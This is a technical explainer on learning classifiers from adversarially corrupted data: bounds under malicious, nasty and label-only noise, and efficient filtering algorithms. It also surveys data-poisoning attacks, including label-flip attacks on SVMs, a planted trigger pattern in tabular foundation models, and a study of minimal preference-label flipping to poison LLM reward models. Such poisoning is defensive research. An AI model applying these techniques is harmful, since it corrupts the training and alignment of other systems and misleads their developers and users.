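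Linearity lets us treat the search as a game in which the learner chooses h and an opponent then picks the rule against which h does worst. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the learner can do equally well if the opponent instead moves first, announcing a probability distribution over the rules. So we only need to find a good reply to each distribution, which we can do one input at a time.

If a share s of the rules, weighted by the announced probabilities, agree with a row's training label, and h contradicts that label with probability p, then the average loss on the row is 4sp − 2(1 − s), which is at most 0 when p ≤ (1 − s)/(2s). Because h sees only the input, its answer has to be acceptable whichever label the row carries.

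Suppose 60 per cent of the rules classify a message as spam. Then h may answer "legit" with probability at most 33.3 per cent if the row's label is spam, and "spam" with probability at most 75 per cent if the label is legit. To satisfy both limits, h must answer "spam" with probability between 66.7 and 75 per cent. When the rules are evenly split, that probability must be exactly 50 per cent. An acceptable probability always exists because the two limits, a/2 and 1/(2a), sum to at least 1. Here a = (1 − s)/s, and s is the fraction of rules that classify the message as spam.

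Blanc draws seven rules at random from the announced distribution. With probability 16/19, h follows the majority of the seven, and otherwise it follows just one of them. In the example, h outputs "spam" 69.3 per cent of the time. Always following a single random rule would give "spam" 60 per cent of the time, which is too seldom, and following the overall majority would give "spam" every time, which is too often.

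The vote uses seven rules because, near an even split, each extra percentage point of support must raise the probability of the matching answer by exactly two points. A vote of five rules raises it by only 1.875 points. A vote of seven raises it by about 2.19, and occasionally using a single rule instead lowers the average to 2.

Using so few voters also keeps the classifier simple enough to generalise. The majority votes of seven rules form a class whose VC dimension is at most a constant times that of the original class. A sample size proportional to the VC dimension divided by ε² is therefore enough to bring the clean error within ε of ½·η/(1 − η). If ½ is relaxed to 0.51, the sample size need only be proportional to the VC dimension divided by ε, up to logarithmic factors. To avoid playing the game against every distribution, the learner starts with one rule, repeatedly uses ERM on reweighted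 data to find the rule against which h currently does worst, and adds that rule to the mixture. The number of rounds is proportional to 1/ε.

Mixing the rules of the class without taking a vote cannot guarantee an error within the limit of 5.6 per cent. Suppose there are ten kinds of message, and each rule in the class marks exactly one kind as spam. The training data contain all ten kinds equally often, always labelled "legit". This can happen at a malicious noise rate of 10 per cent if the spam kind never occurs in clean mail and the adversary supplies it with the label "legit". Because every rule marks some kind as spam, any mixture of the rules has an error of at least 10 per cent for at least one choice of the true rule. A majority vote of three rules that each mark a different kind would call everything legitimate, which makes no mistakes on the clean mail.

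### What deletion adds under nasty noise

The same learner also improves on ERM under nasty noise. It still makes at most ηm/2 mistakes on average on the untouched examples, and it may be wrong on all ηm clean examples the adversary removed. Its error is therefore at most 3η/2 + ε. Previously, the best lower bound for randomised hypotheses was η and the best upper bound was 2η.

Blanc proved that 3η/2 is optimal for a learner that must handle every clean distribution. To see why, suppose there are 83 kinds of message, and the class contains every way of labelling them. Kind A makes up 10 per cent of clean mail, kind B 9 per cent, and each of the other 81 kinds 1 per cent. With η = 10 per cent, the adversary replaces nine-tenths of the A messages with wrongly labelled B messages and flips the label on the remaining tenth.

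In the resulting data, B makes up 18 per cent and carries each label equally often. The other 82 kinds each make up 1 per cent and have consistent labels, but the label on one of them, A, is wrong. If A could have been any of the 82, the learner cannot tell which label is wrong. Changing one at random would usually add a mistake, so it is best to trust them all and toss a coin on B. The coin toss adds 4.5 percentage points of error and the wrong label on A adds 10, for a total of 14.5 per cent. As the number of kinds grows, the total approaches 15 per cent.

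Blanc and colleagues left open whether randomised hypotheses could reduce the η added by the earlier conversion, which turns a malicious-noise learner with error e into a nasty-noise learner with error about e(1 − η) + η. The limit shows that they can't. The best randomised learner has e = ½·η/(1 − η) under malicious noise, so its converted error is about 3η/2, and reducing the added η would bring that error below the limit.

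### When the learner knows the clean distribution

A learner given the clean distribution could detect that A makes up 1 per cent of the data instead of the expected 10 per cent. It still couldn't determine whether the remaining A messages have the right label, but it could calculate that the adversary changed at least 9 per cent of the sample if the label is right and at least 10 per cent if it is wrong.

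Suppose the learner tosses a fair coin on B and follows the training label on A 55 per cent of the time. If the label on A is right, its error is 4.5 + 4.5 = 9 per cent. If the label is wrong, its error is 4.5 + 5.5 = 10 per cent. Either way, the error is no larger than the amount of corruption needed to produce the data. The learner can still follow the labels on the other 81 kinds, because the adversary would have to corrupt another 1 per cent of the sample to make each one wrong, and each wrong label would add only 1 percentage point of error.

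The general method is the same. For each rule c, the learner calculates how much of the sample the adversary must have changed if c is true. It takes a set F of inputs, counts the share of rows that either contradict c or have inputs in F, and subtracts the probability of F under the clean distribution. This difference is close to zero on an untampered sample labelled by c, and each row the adversary changes can raise it by at most 1/m. The largest difference over a suitably simple family of sets, some of them randomised, is therefore a lower limit on the share of rows changed. Another minimax argument shows that, for every rule, the error of a single randomised hypothesis is at most slightly above that rule's limit. The true rule's limit is at most about η, so the clean error is at most η + ε.

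No learner can guarantee an error below η. In the two-message example for nasty noise, the clean distribution is the same under both rules, so knowing it doesn't help. The best coin toss on v gives an error of η. The same reasoning shows that knowing the clean distribution can't lower the general limit for malicious noise.

Instead of a full description of the clean distribution, the learner can use a sample of unlabelled inputs that the adversary can't alter. The size of this sample is proportional to the VC dimension divided by ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors, which is more than the number of labelled examples the learner needs. Blanc leaves open whether a learner can efficiently reach an error of η by calling ERM.

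The limits below are for large samples, so a learner with finite data also has to add ε.

| Noise model | Classifier | Lowest error any learner can guarantee | At η = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Deterministic | η/(1 − η) | 11.1% |
| Malicious | Randomised | ½·η/(1 − η) | 5.6% |
| Nasty | Deterministic | 2η | 20% |
| Nasty, any clean distribution | Randomised | 3η/2 | 15% |
| Nasty, known clean distribution | Randomised | η | 10% |

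### Why deterministic classifiers fail only on heavy points

The lower bounds for deterministic classifiers depend on v being a heavy point, a single input that makes up a large share of the mail. If every input is rare, the learner can make the randomised hypothesis deterministic by tossing the coins in advance, once for each possible input, and fixing the results. Over many rare inputs, the error of the fixed hypothesis averages out to about the expected error of the randomised one.

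Blanc shows that this adds an error of order √(p ln(1/δ)) at most, where p is the probability of the most common input and δ is the chance of failure. If p is one in a million and δ is 1 per cent, Hoeffding's inequality limits the added error to about 0.15 percentage points for independent coin tosses. The learner doesn't have to store a toss for every possible message, because it can generate them on demand from a short random seed and a suitable function. So when no single input is very common, a deterministic classifier can come close to the limits for randomised ones.

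Blanc argues that heavy points matter little in practice, since a learner can memorise their labels. This works if v makes up more than 2η of clean mail under nasty noise, or more than η/(1 − η) under malicious noise, because the adversary then can't give most copies of v the wrong label. At or below those shares, memorising the majority label can fail. In the two-message examples, v is exactly at the threshold, so its labels tie. A defender who can check a few common messages by hand could resolve such ties.

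### When even the best classifier makes mistakes

All the limits above assume that some rule in the class classifies every clean example correctly. Yan, Gong and colleagues (2011) did not make this assumption in *Classification under Data Contamination with Application to Remote Sensing Image Mis-registration*. They studied how much accuracy a land-use classifier loses when satellite images are slightly misaligned, so that some pixels get data from a neighbouring field. They modelled the misaligned pixels as Huber contamination.

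Yan and colleagues' result covers universally consistent learners. Given enough data from any distribution, such a learner approaches the lowest error any classifier can achieve on it, called the Bayes risk, R\*. Certain support vector machines have this property, and so does AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers, if it stops training early enough. On contaminated data, a consistent learner approaches the best classifier for the mixture of clean examples and outliers. Yan and colleagues proved that this classifier's error on clean data exceeds R\* by at most η/(1 − η).

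To see why, suppose 80 per cent of the clean messages of some kind are spam. The best answer for that kind is "spam", and the opposite answer raises its error from 20 to 80 per cent. The added error equals the margin of 60 points between the two labels. For "legit" to become the better answer on the mixture, there must be enough outliers of this kind to cancel that margin:

η·O(x) ≥ (1 − η)·D(x)·margin(x).

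The added error from kind x, D(x)·margin(x), is therefore at most O(x)·η/(1 − η). The probabilities O(x) add up to at most 1, so the total added error over all the kinds where the answer changes is at most η/(1 − η).

According to Yan and colleagues, the error reaches this bound only if η = (½ − R\*)/(1 − R\*), the outliers always carry the less likely label, and the share of outliers at each x is proportional to D(x)·margin(x). There are then just enough outliers to reverse every answer. With a Bayes risk of 40 per cent, this happens at a contamination rate of 16.7 per cent and raises the error to 60 per cent.

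That condition is stricter than necessary because the outliers don't have to cover every kind of message. Suppose R\* is 0, η is 10 per cent, and the adversary puts all the outliers on messages that make up just under 11.1 per cent of clean mail. This reverses the answer on those messages and brings the added error as close to η/(1 − η) as we like. The bound is therefore sharp at low contamination rates too.

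The formula is the same as ERM's limit under malicious noise, but neither result implies the other. The ERM limit requires a perfect rule in a class of finite VC dimension, and it specifies a sample size. The bound for consistent learners also covers classifiers of infinite VC dimension, such as support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel, but it holds only as the sample size tends to infinity. It assumes independent draws from one fixed mixture, so it doesn't cover an adversary who reacts to the sample.

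Yan and colleagues tested support vector machines on three synthetic datasets and ten from the public UC Irvine repository. They contaminated between 1 and 10 per cent of the training data by flipping labels, swapping in the feature values of other examples, or replacing features with random numbers, some of them extreme. They also simulated a satellite image of cropland and shifted it by two amounts, equivalent to roughly 3 and 4 per cent contamination. Accuracy on the image fell from 98.02 per cent to 98.01 and 97.99 per cent. They also collected AdaBoost results on nine datasets from earlier publications, where flipping 5 per cent of the labels had raised the error by 0.35 to 3.16 percentage points, below the two-class bound of 5.3 points at that rate.

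Yan and colleagues concluded that their bound is fairly tight, but these figures are weak evidence for it. Accuracy on the cropland image fell by a few hundredths of a percentage point, while the bound allows a loss of at least 3 points. They attributed the small loss to fields being much larger than a pixel. Their contamination was also random, and random errors partly cancel out, whereas a worst-case adversary would put every outlier where it changes an answer.

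## How much harm can be done by changing labels alone?

The harm depends on whether the examples to be corrupted are chosen at random or by the adversary. If they are chosen at random and make up less than half the data, an adversary who can change only their labels can't stop ERM from learning the true rule, given enough data and a concept class that contains that rule. If the adversary chooses them, ERM's clean error can reach 2η, as high as when the adversary can rewrite whole rows.

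Both cases can arise when people label data for pay. Suppose dishonest annotators do a fraction η of the work. If the employer assigns messages at random, the dishonest annotators can mislabel only the messages they receive. If annotators choose their messages from a list, the dishonest ones can all choose and mislabel the same kind of message.

### Five models of label noise

In random classification noise, which Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proposed in 1988, each label flips independently with the same probability η. Class-conditional noise has one flip rate for spam and another for legitimate mail. In Massart noise, the flip rate η(x) can differ from message to message but never exceeds a limit below one half. This is more realistic for human annotators, who find some messages harder to judge than others.

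The remaining two models are the label-only versions of malicious and nasty noise. In malicious classification noise, each example is again selected independently with probability η, and the adversary may set only the labels of the selected examples. In nasty classification noise, the adversary picks a fraction η of the clean sample and flips those labels.

| Model | Who picks the examples? | What happens to their labels? | ERM's worst error with unlimited data |
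|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Chance, at rate η | They flip | 0 |
| Class-conditional noise | Chance, at one rate per class | They flip | 0 if both rates are below ½ |
| Massart noise | Chance, at a rate of at most η that depends on the message | They flip | 0 |
| Malicious classification noise | Chance, at rate η | The adversary sets them | 0 |
| Nasty classification noise | The adversary | The adversary flips them | 2η |

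The last column assumes that the class contains the true rule, has finite VC dimension, and that η is below one half.

### Random flips keep the rules in order

Call the probability that a rule h disagrees with a noisy label its noisy error. Under random classification noise, a disagreement can come about in two ways. Either the label is right and h is wrong, which has probability (1 − η)·R(h), or the label is wrong and h is right, which has probability η·(1 − R(h)). Adding the two gives

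noisy error = η + (1 − 2η)·R(h).

Since 1 − 2η is positive, a rule with a lower clean error also has a lower noisy error. In the toy filter with ten kinds of message, "links ≥ 5", "links ≥ 6" and "links ≥ 8" have clean errors of 0, 10 and 30 per cent. At η = 0.2 their noisy errors are 20, 26 and 38 per cent. So the rule that fits the noisy labels best is still the best rule, even if no rule in the class is perfect.

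When the flip rate varies between messages, the true rule still has the lowest noisy error if every rate is below one half, but imperfect rules can change order. Each message that h gets wrong adds its probability times 1 − 2η(x) to the noisy error, so mistakes on messages with unreliable labels count for less. Suppose the class contains only "links ≥ 4", with a clean error of 10 per cent, and "links ≥ 7", with 20 per cent. If annotators mislabel messages with five or six links 45 per cent of the time and make no other mistakes, the noisy errors are 19 and 11 per cent, and ERM picks the worse rule.

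Class-conditional noise can mislead ERM even when the true rule is available. Theorists usually require only that the two noise rates sum to less than one, so one of them may exceed one half. Diochnos gives the example of pseudo-labels, which an earlier classifier assigns to unlabelled data and which may be mostly wrong in some regions. Suppose 60 per cent of spam gets the label "legit" and 10 per cent of legitimate mail gets the label "spam". In the toy filter, the true rule then has a noisy error of 35 per cent, while a rule that lets everything through has only 25 per cent. A "spam" label is still evidence of spam, since spam gets it four times as often as legitimate mail. A learner that knew the two rates could therefore correct for them by weighting the labels, but plain ERM doesn't.

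### The price of random flips in examples

Label noise at rate η multiplies the gap in error between two rules by 1 − 2η. If a rule has a clean error of 10 per cent, its error on noisy labels is 8 percentage points higher than the true rule's at η = 0.1 and 2 points higher at η = 0.4. The learner needs more data to detect the smaller gap.

Let |H| be the number of rules in the class, and call a rule bad if its clean error is at least ε. Every bad rule's noisy error exceeds the true rule's by at least ε(1 − 2η). If each rule's training error is within half that distance of its noisy error, no bad rule can beat the true one. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a given rule misses this tolerance is at most 2·exp(−mε²(1 − 2η)²/2). Requiring this to be at most δ/|H| for each rule keeps the total risk of failure below δ, and gives Angluin and Laird's sample size:

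m ≥ 2ε⁻²(1 − 2η)⁻² ln(2|H|/δ).

For a class of 1,000 rules, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it comes to:

| η | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 2,100 |
| 0.1 | about 3,300 |
| 0.3 | about 13,000 |
| 0.4 | about 53,000 |
| 0.49 | about 5.3 million |

For an infinite class, a term based on the VC dimension replaces ln|H|. Laird later found a smaller sample size for random noise, one that grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

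A learner can run ERM without knowing η, but needs an upper limit on η to decide how much data to collect. Under random noise, the learner can find one from the data, because the lowest noisy error in the class is η when the class contains the true rule. Angluin and Laird's method tries the limits 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, with a new and larger sample each time. It stops once the lowest training error is below the current limit by at least half the distance from that limit to 1/2. Diochnos shows that, when the method succeeds, the resulting limit is at least a quarter as far from 1/2 as η is. Using this limit instead of η in the formula therefore multiplies the sample size by at most 16. The method isn't safe against an adversary, who could leave the labels alone while the learner measures the noise and start flipping them afterwards.

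### Why a malicious labeller does no more harm than chance

Robert Sloan proved that the same sample size is enough for ERM under malicious classification noise. The proof starts by flipping every label that the coin tosses allow the adversary to set. This produces a sample with random classification noise, in which the true rule very probably makes fewer mistakes than any bad rule. The adversary then restores the labels they would have left alone.

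Each restored label lowers the true rule's mistake count by one. If a bad rule is also right on that message, its count falls by one too, and the true rule's lead doesn't change. If the bad rule is wrong there, its count rises by one, and the lead grows by two. So the adversary can't do better against ERM than flipping every label they are given, which random noise already does. Diochnos calls this something of a naming paradox, since the learner generally faces fewer wrong labels under "malicious" noise than under random noise at the same rate.

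The argument compares the labels row by row, so it holds even if the adversary sees the whole sample and every coin toss before acting. It also covers Massart noise, and class-conditional noise with both rates at most η, because a malicious labeller could imitate either by flipping only some of the labels they receive.

An adversary who can replace whole examples can do more harm than a malicious labeller, because they can add wrongly labelled copies of one message until half of that message's labels are wrong. A malicious labeller can relabel only about a fraction η of a message's copies, however common the message is, so most of its labels stay correct if η is below one half. This gives the employer with dishonest annotators a reason to assign the work at random.

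Sloan's theorem requires the true rule to be in the class. If it isn't, a malicious labeller at η = 0.45 could mislabel only the messages with five or six links, and ERM would again select "links ≥ 7" over "links ≥ 4".

### When the adversary picks the labels

In his November 2026 chapter, Diochnos shows how much changes when the adversary can choose which labels to flip. His example uses symmetric functions, which take n yes/no features and depend only on how many are "yes". An example is a filter that counts the warning signs in a message, regardless of which ones they are. All messages with the same number of signs form a layer. A symmetric function must give every message in a layer the same label, so ERM chooses the most common label among that layer's training examples.

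Suppose there are ten warning signs, all 1,024 combinations are equally common, and the sample contains one message of each. Of these messages, 120 have three signs. An adversary who flips the labels of 61 of them, or 6.0 per cent of the sample, makes the wrong label the majority among the 120. ERM then mislabels every message with three signs, and its clean error is 11.7 per cent. If the 6 per cent had been picked at random, the adversary could have expected to relabel only about seven of the 120, too few to change the majority.

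To force an error of e, the adversary picks layers with a total probability of at least e and flips just over half of the labels in each. This takes slightly more than e/2 of the labels. Diochnos assumes enough features to give every layer a small probability, so that the total doesn't exceed e by much. With uniformly distributed inputs, a target error of 10 per cent and a limit of 6 per cent on flipped labels, his condition requires about 1,600 features.

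More data only helps the adversary here. They need a sample that contains every chosen layer and in which the flips fit the budget, and a larger sample is more likely to meet both conditions.

The attack does almost as much harm to ERM as any adversary could, because the earlier count of ERM's mistakes shows that its error is at most about 2η here too. But ERM fails in this example partly because it is restricted to symmetric rules. No single combination of signs is common, so a classifier outside the class could call half of the three-sign combinations spam and the other half legitimate. If it chose the halves at random, its expected error would be 5.9 per cent instead of 11.7.

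### The best that any learner can do

No learner that returns a deterministic classifier can guarantee an error below 2η under nasty classification noise. The two-message example that proved this limit for nasty noise also applies here, because its adversary changed only labels. With a randomised hypothesis, the limit is η, and *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* gives a learner that comes within ε of it.

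When an adversary can change only a fraction η of the labels, a learner can guarantee an error of at most about η. This is better than the 3η/2 it can guarantee against full nasty noise when it doesn't know the clean distribution. The improvement is possible because the adversary can't delete or add inputs, so the inputs are still a fair sample from the clean distribution. The learner can therefore look for a randomised hypothesis h that disagrees with each rule c in the class on no larger a share of the sample than the training labels do. The true rule disagrees with at most about a fraction η of the labels, so h is wrong on at most about a fraction η of the inputs.

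A minimax argument like the one for malicious noise shows that such an h exists. If an opponent announces a probability distribution over the rules, h can answer each input with the majority vote weighted by that distribution. The training label can't agree with more of the rules, by weight, than the majority answer does, so on average h disagrees with the rules no more than the labels do. A vote among a number of rules proportional to 1/ε² approximates the majority well enough. The learner needs a sample size proportional to the VC dimension divided by ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors, and on the order of 1/ε² calls to ERM.

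The learner for malicious noise used a vote of seven rules, deliberately weaker than the overall majority. It also works here, but guarantees only 3η/2. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* proves that no single algorithm can reach the optimum for both malicious noise and label-only corruption, even for a class of VC dimension 1 and with unlimited data. With deterministic classifiers, by contrast, ERM is optimal for both.

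### Two ways to measure agnostic error

In the agnostic noise version of this model, the adversary chooses in advance a corrupted labelling f, possibly randomised, that differs from the true rule on at most a fraction η of clean mail. The learner then receives independent examples labelled by f. Its error can mean disagreement with either the true rule or f, and the choice changes which learner has the lowest error.

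In the same two-message example at η = 10 per cent, v makes up 20 per cent of clean mail. If v is really spam, the adversary lets f label v "spam" half the time.

| Answer on v | Error against the true rule | Error against f |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0% | 10% |
| Legit | 20% | 10% |
| Fair coin toss | 10% | 10% |

Measured against f, all three answers are equally good, and ERM already achieves the optimal error of about η. The coin toss is better only when measured against the true rule, where it avoids the risk of a 20 per cent error. The usual guarantee in agnostic learning bounds the error by that of the best rule plus ε, on the distribution that produced the training data. If those data contain adversarial labels, a guarantee of η + ε against f allows an error of up to 2η + ε on clean mail.

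### Experiments on support vector machines

Security researchers began to test deliberately chosen label flips on support vector machines in the early 2010s. In *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) used a heuristic that preferentially flipped the labels of examples the original classifier had classified with high confidence. They coordinated the flips on either side of a randomly drawn boundary so that the classifier's boundary would turn in one direction. After many random trials, they kept the most damaging set of flips. They also proposed a support vector machine that corrects for label noise.

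Xiao, Xiao and Eckert treated the choice of flips as an optimisation problem in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (2012). Their method, ALFA, searches for labels that the original classifier fits badly but a retrained one would fit well. It allows fractional flips, alternates between training the classifier and adjusting the flips, then rounds the result. For 300 training examples this took about three seconds. They also tried to find the best 20 flips by exhaustive search, which would have required checking more than 7 × 10³⁰ combinations, and gave up after a month on a 12-core workstation.

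Researchers flipped 20 deliberately chosen labels on two synthetic datasets with 100 training examples each. The error of a support vector machine with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which can draw curved boundaries, rose from 3.2 to 32.4 per cent on one dataset and from 5.1 to 40.8 per cent on the other. Twenty random flips hardly changed the error. Of the deliberate strategies, flipping the labels nearest the boundary did the least damage, since these classifiers already tolerate some mistakes there. The noise-correcting machine from 2011 withstood random flips but still performed badly under ALFA.

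Xiao, Xiao and Eckert also measured what share of the labels an attacker must flip to bring the error to 50 per cent, the level of random guessing. Across ten real datasets with 300 training examples each, the ranges were:

| Kernel | ALFA | Random flips |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 17.4–43.2% | 36.9–47.6% |
| RBF | 3.9–23.3% | 11.6–46.7% |

Under the 2η limit, an attacker would need to flip at least 25 per cent of the labels to cause an error of 50 per cent. With the RBF kernel, ALFA reached that error with fewer flips on all ten datasets. This is consistent with the theory, which concerns ERM on large samples when the class contains a perfect rule. The attacked classifiers minimised a different loss on a few hundred examples, and on some datasets they made many mistakes even without an attack. The small samples probably explain part of the gap, since the share of labels ALFA had to flip with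 the RBF kernel rose on nine of the ten datasets as the training set grew from 100 to 300 examples.

In a later paper with Biggio and others, Xiao and colleagues added a slower attack that builds sets of flips one label at a time and keeps the sets that raise the error most. With 10 per cent of the labels flipped, this attack raised the error of a support vector machine with an RBF kernel on synthetic data from 2.5 to 21.75 per cent, compared with 5.9 per cent for the most damaging of ten random sets of flips. On five real datasets, with settings tuned by cross-validation, the optimised attacks brought the error close to 50 per cent at a flip rate of 20 per cent, while simple strategies barely reached 30 per cent. All these attackers had complete knowledge of the training data and the learning algorithm.

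Earlier work had recommended bounded kernels such as the RBF kernel because they limit the influence of extreme feature values. Xiao and colleagues found that these kernels didn't help against label flips, which don't change the features, and that a flexible boundary may even be easier to distort. Their introduction also mistakenly gives η/(1 − η) as a lower bound on the error under random label noise. That bound applies to malicious noise, and random label flips alone don't impose it.

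### Label flips against current models

Tabular foundation models are pretrained networks that classify the rows of a table using labelled rows supplied with the query, without retraining. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) gave two of these models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, 2,000 labelled records of network traffic and relabelled some of the attack records as benign. This is one-sided class-conditional noise. Most attack records kept the correct label at every noise rate they tried.

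| Labels flipped | Accuracy of TabPFN-2.5 | Accuracy of TabICL |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| 10% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| 20% | 98.9% | 88.2% |

TabICL's result at 20 per cent varied widely, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points over five trials. The flips weren't optimised against the models, so these figures don't establish the worst case. When Nassiri and colleagues could also alter features, they planted an artificial pattern in only ten records and labelled them benign. TabPFN-2.5 then classified 96 per cent of attack traffic with that pattern as benign, and TabICL 99.7 per cent.

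Simpler models also differ in how much flipped labels harm them. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that flipping 20 per cent of the labels in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 7 percentage points but that of a random forest only slightly.

A classifier's overall accuracy on clean data can also stay high when an attack makes it misclassify most of a rare class. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), an attack on a vehicle classifier changed 48 training labels (0.5 per cent of the total) from "truck" to "car". The classifier then labelled 95.7 per cent of trucks as cars, but its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6 per cent. Trucks made up only about 3 per cent of the data, so misclassifying all of them could lower overall accuracy by at most about 3 points.

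Language models also learn from labels when annotators mark the better of two answers. A reward model learns to predict these preferences, and developers then train the language model to score well on it. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) studied the minimum number of preference labels an attacker must flip to produce a chosen reward model. The attacker can change any label but none of the answers, so the attack is closer to nasty classification noise than to malicious classification noise.

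They analysed a reward model that is linear in n fixed features. The matrix Φ has one column for each of the N comparisons, holding the difference between the two answers' features, and the vector ζ lists the changes to the label probabilities. The trained reward model depends on ζ only through the product Φζ. When N is much larger than n, many sets of changes give the same product, and the attacker can use convex optimisation to find the smallest. The same calculation can reduce the number of flips in an existing attack without changing its effect. In their experiments, the reductions were largest when there were few features relative to the number of comparisons.

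The exact bounds apply to an idealised attacker who can shift each label's probability by any amount, but a real annotator must choose one answer or the other. Kusaka and colleagues therefore tested how well the method works with actual flips. The attacker also chooses the comparisons, so the finding that few label changes are enough doesn't apply to an annotator who receives comparisons at random.

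## Which guarantees can be reached in reasonable computing time?

For many concept classes, a learner can come close to the limits of 2η for deterministic classifiers and η for randomised ones in polynomial time if it knows the distribution of the clean inputs. ERM reaches 2η without that knowledge, but for many classes there is no known way to run it in polynomial time.

### Why ERM is often infeasible

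Each of the toy filter's rules uses one feature, so ERM can try them all. A halfspace multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and marks the message as spam if the total exceeds a threshold. Halfspaces can divide 1,000 messages in about a million ways with two features, and in more than 10⁸⁵ ways with 50.

On clean data, linear programming quickly finds a halfspace that makes no mistakes. On contaminated data there may be no such halfspace, and the learner has to choose which rows to misclassify. Finding the halfspace with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard, as Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues recall in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026).

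A learner that may return some other kind of classifier could in principle avoid this problem, but theorists believe it would also need too much time if the labels are adversarial and the inputs can have any distribution. According to *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026), even doing slightly better than random guessing is intractable in this setting.

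Efficient algorithms therefore assume a particular distribution of clean inputs, such as a Gaussian or yes/no features set by fair coin tosses. The learner also receives a reference sample that the adversary can't alter, made up of unlabelled inputs from this distribution. "Efficient" means that for a fixed ε, the running time is at most some power of the number of features, d, though that power can be very large.

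### Fitting a polynomial when only labels are wrong

In 2008, Adam Kalai, Adam Klivans and others showed how to avoid the search when only labels are wrong. A label y of +1 stands for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. Their method assumes that some polynomial of degree ℓ is close to the true rule on average over clean mail. The learner finds the polynomial p of degree ℓ that minimises the average distance |y − p(x)| from the training labels. Unlike the number of mistakes, this average changes gradually with the coefficients, and linear programming can minimise it. The learner then chooses a cutoff and marks a message x as spam if p(x) exceeds it.

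A flipped label changes a row's distance from p\* by at most 2, so flipping a fraction η of the labels raises the average distance by at most 2η. The fitted polynomial is, on average, at least as close to the labels as p\* is. A cutoff drawn at random between −1 and 1 misclassifies a row with probability at most half its distance. For example, a spam message with label 1 and fitted value 0.4 has distance 0.6, so it is misclassified 30 per cent of the time. Some cutoff therefore disagrees with at most about η of the training labels, as ERM's rule would.

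The running time depends on the number of coefficients. With 100 features, a polynomial of degree 3 has 176,851 coefficients, and one of degree 10 has about 47 trillion. A smaller ε requires a closer approximation and therefore a higher degree.

### How one distant outlier ruins the fit

The method fails if the adversary can also change features. Take a single Gaussian feature x, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the rule "spam if x > 0". The cubic polynomial closest to this rule in average squared distance is about 1.197x − 0.133x³. At x = 100 its value is about −133,000. In a sample of 10,000 messages, one planted message at that point raises the polynomial's average distance from the labels by about 13, whereas flipping every label could raise it by at most 2. The learner will then choose a polynomial that stays small at x = 100, even if it classifies ordinary mail badly. Klivans,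 Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* that this damage has no limit, because polynomials grow without bound far from the origin.

With one feature, the learner could discard x = 100 as implausible. With many features, a harmful example can look ordinary. Suppose there are 10,000 independent Gaussian features and the true rule gives them equal weight. A planted message in which every feature is one standard deviation above average has no unusual feature, and its distance from the average message is 100, which is typical of clean mail. But along the direction the rule uses, it lies 100 standard deviations from the average. The learner doesn't know this direction in advance, so it has to check every direction.

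### Iterative polynomial filtering

In 2025, Klivans and colleagues solved this problem by filtering the data before fitting. Their filter relies on the fact that a polynomial that is close to zero on clean inputs should also have a small average on the training inputs. If it doesn't, the rows where it is large are suspect. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Consider all polynomials up to a chosen degree whose average absolute value on the reference sample is tiny and whose average square is bounded. Delete every training row on which any of them exceeds a very high cap.
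2. Find the one with the largest average on the remaining training inputs. This is a convex optimisation problem, so the learner doesn't have to try the polynomials one by one.
3. If that average is within the tolerance, stop filtering and go to step 5.
4. Otherwise, find the lowest cutoff that the polynomial's absolute value exceeds at least R times as often on the training inputs as on the reference sample, plus a small allowance for chance. Delete the training rows above this cutoff and return to step 2.
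5. Fit a polynomial to the labels of the remaining rows, as in the label-only method, and choose a cutoff for classification.

Step 4 can always find a cutoff. If the training inputs exceeded every cutoff less than R times as often as the reference inputs, the polynomial's average on the training data would be at most about R times its tiny average on the reference sample. That is within the tolerance, so the algorithm would already have stopped.

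For contamination at a rate η, the learner sets R = 2. Suppose 0.5 per cent of the reference inputs and 1 per cent of 10,000 training inputs exceed the cutoff. The algorithm then deletes 100 rows. At most about 50 of these can be clean, so it deletes at least about as many planted rows as clean ones.

On clean inputs, p\* is close to +1 or −1, so p\*² − 1 is close to zero and is therefore one of the polynomials that the filter checks, even though the learner doesn't know p\*. Once the average of p\*² − 1 on the remaining data is small, the planted rows that remain can do little more harm than the same number of flipped labels.

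The 2η guarantee follows from counting rows. Suppose the adversary replaces 1,000 of 10,000 clean rows, and the filter deletes 600 of the planted ones. The filter also deletes at most about 600 clean rows, and the classifier may get all of them wrong. The 400 planted rows that remain can cause about 400 more mistakes. The classifier may also be wrong on all 1,000 clean rows that the adversary removed. The total is 2,000 mistakes on the original sample, which is a rate of 2η. It would be the same if the filter had deleted more or fewer planted rows. The full guarantee is 2η + ε, and the learner doesn't need η as an input.

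The theorem covers every concept class that low-degree polynomials approximate well in average squared distance. The clean distribution must be hypercontractive, which means polynomials of its inputs rarely take values far above their average size. Gaussian and other log-concave distributions have this property, as do independent yes/no features. Theorists had widely believed that such polynomials could be used to protect only against wrong labels.

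For one halfspace with Gaussian inputs, the running time is d raised to an exponent of order 1/ε⁸, ignoring logarithmic factors. For an intersection of k halfspaces, where a message is spam only if it passes all k tests, the exponent is of order log(k)/ε⁸. An earlier algorithm for intersections guaranteed an error of 4η + ε with an exponent of order k⁶/ε⁴. With ten halfspaces, k⁶ is a million, while log k is 2.3. A much faster algorithm from 2018 has an error bound proportional to at least η^(1/11), which is 28 per cent when the adversary controls just one example in a million.

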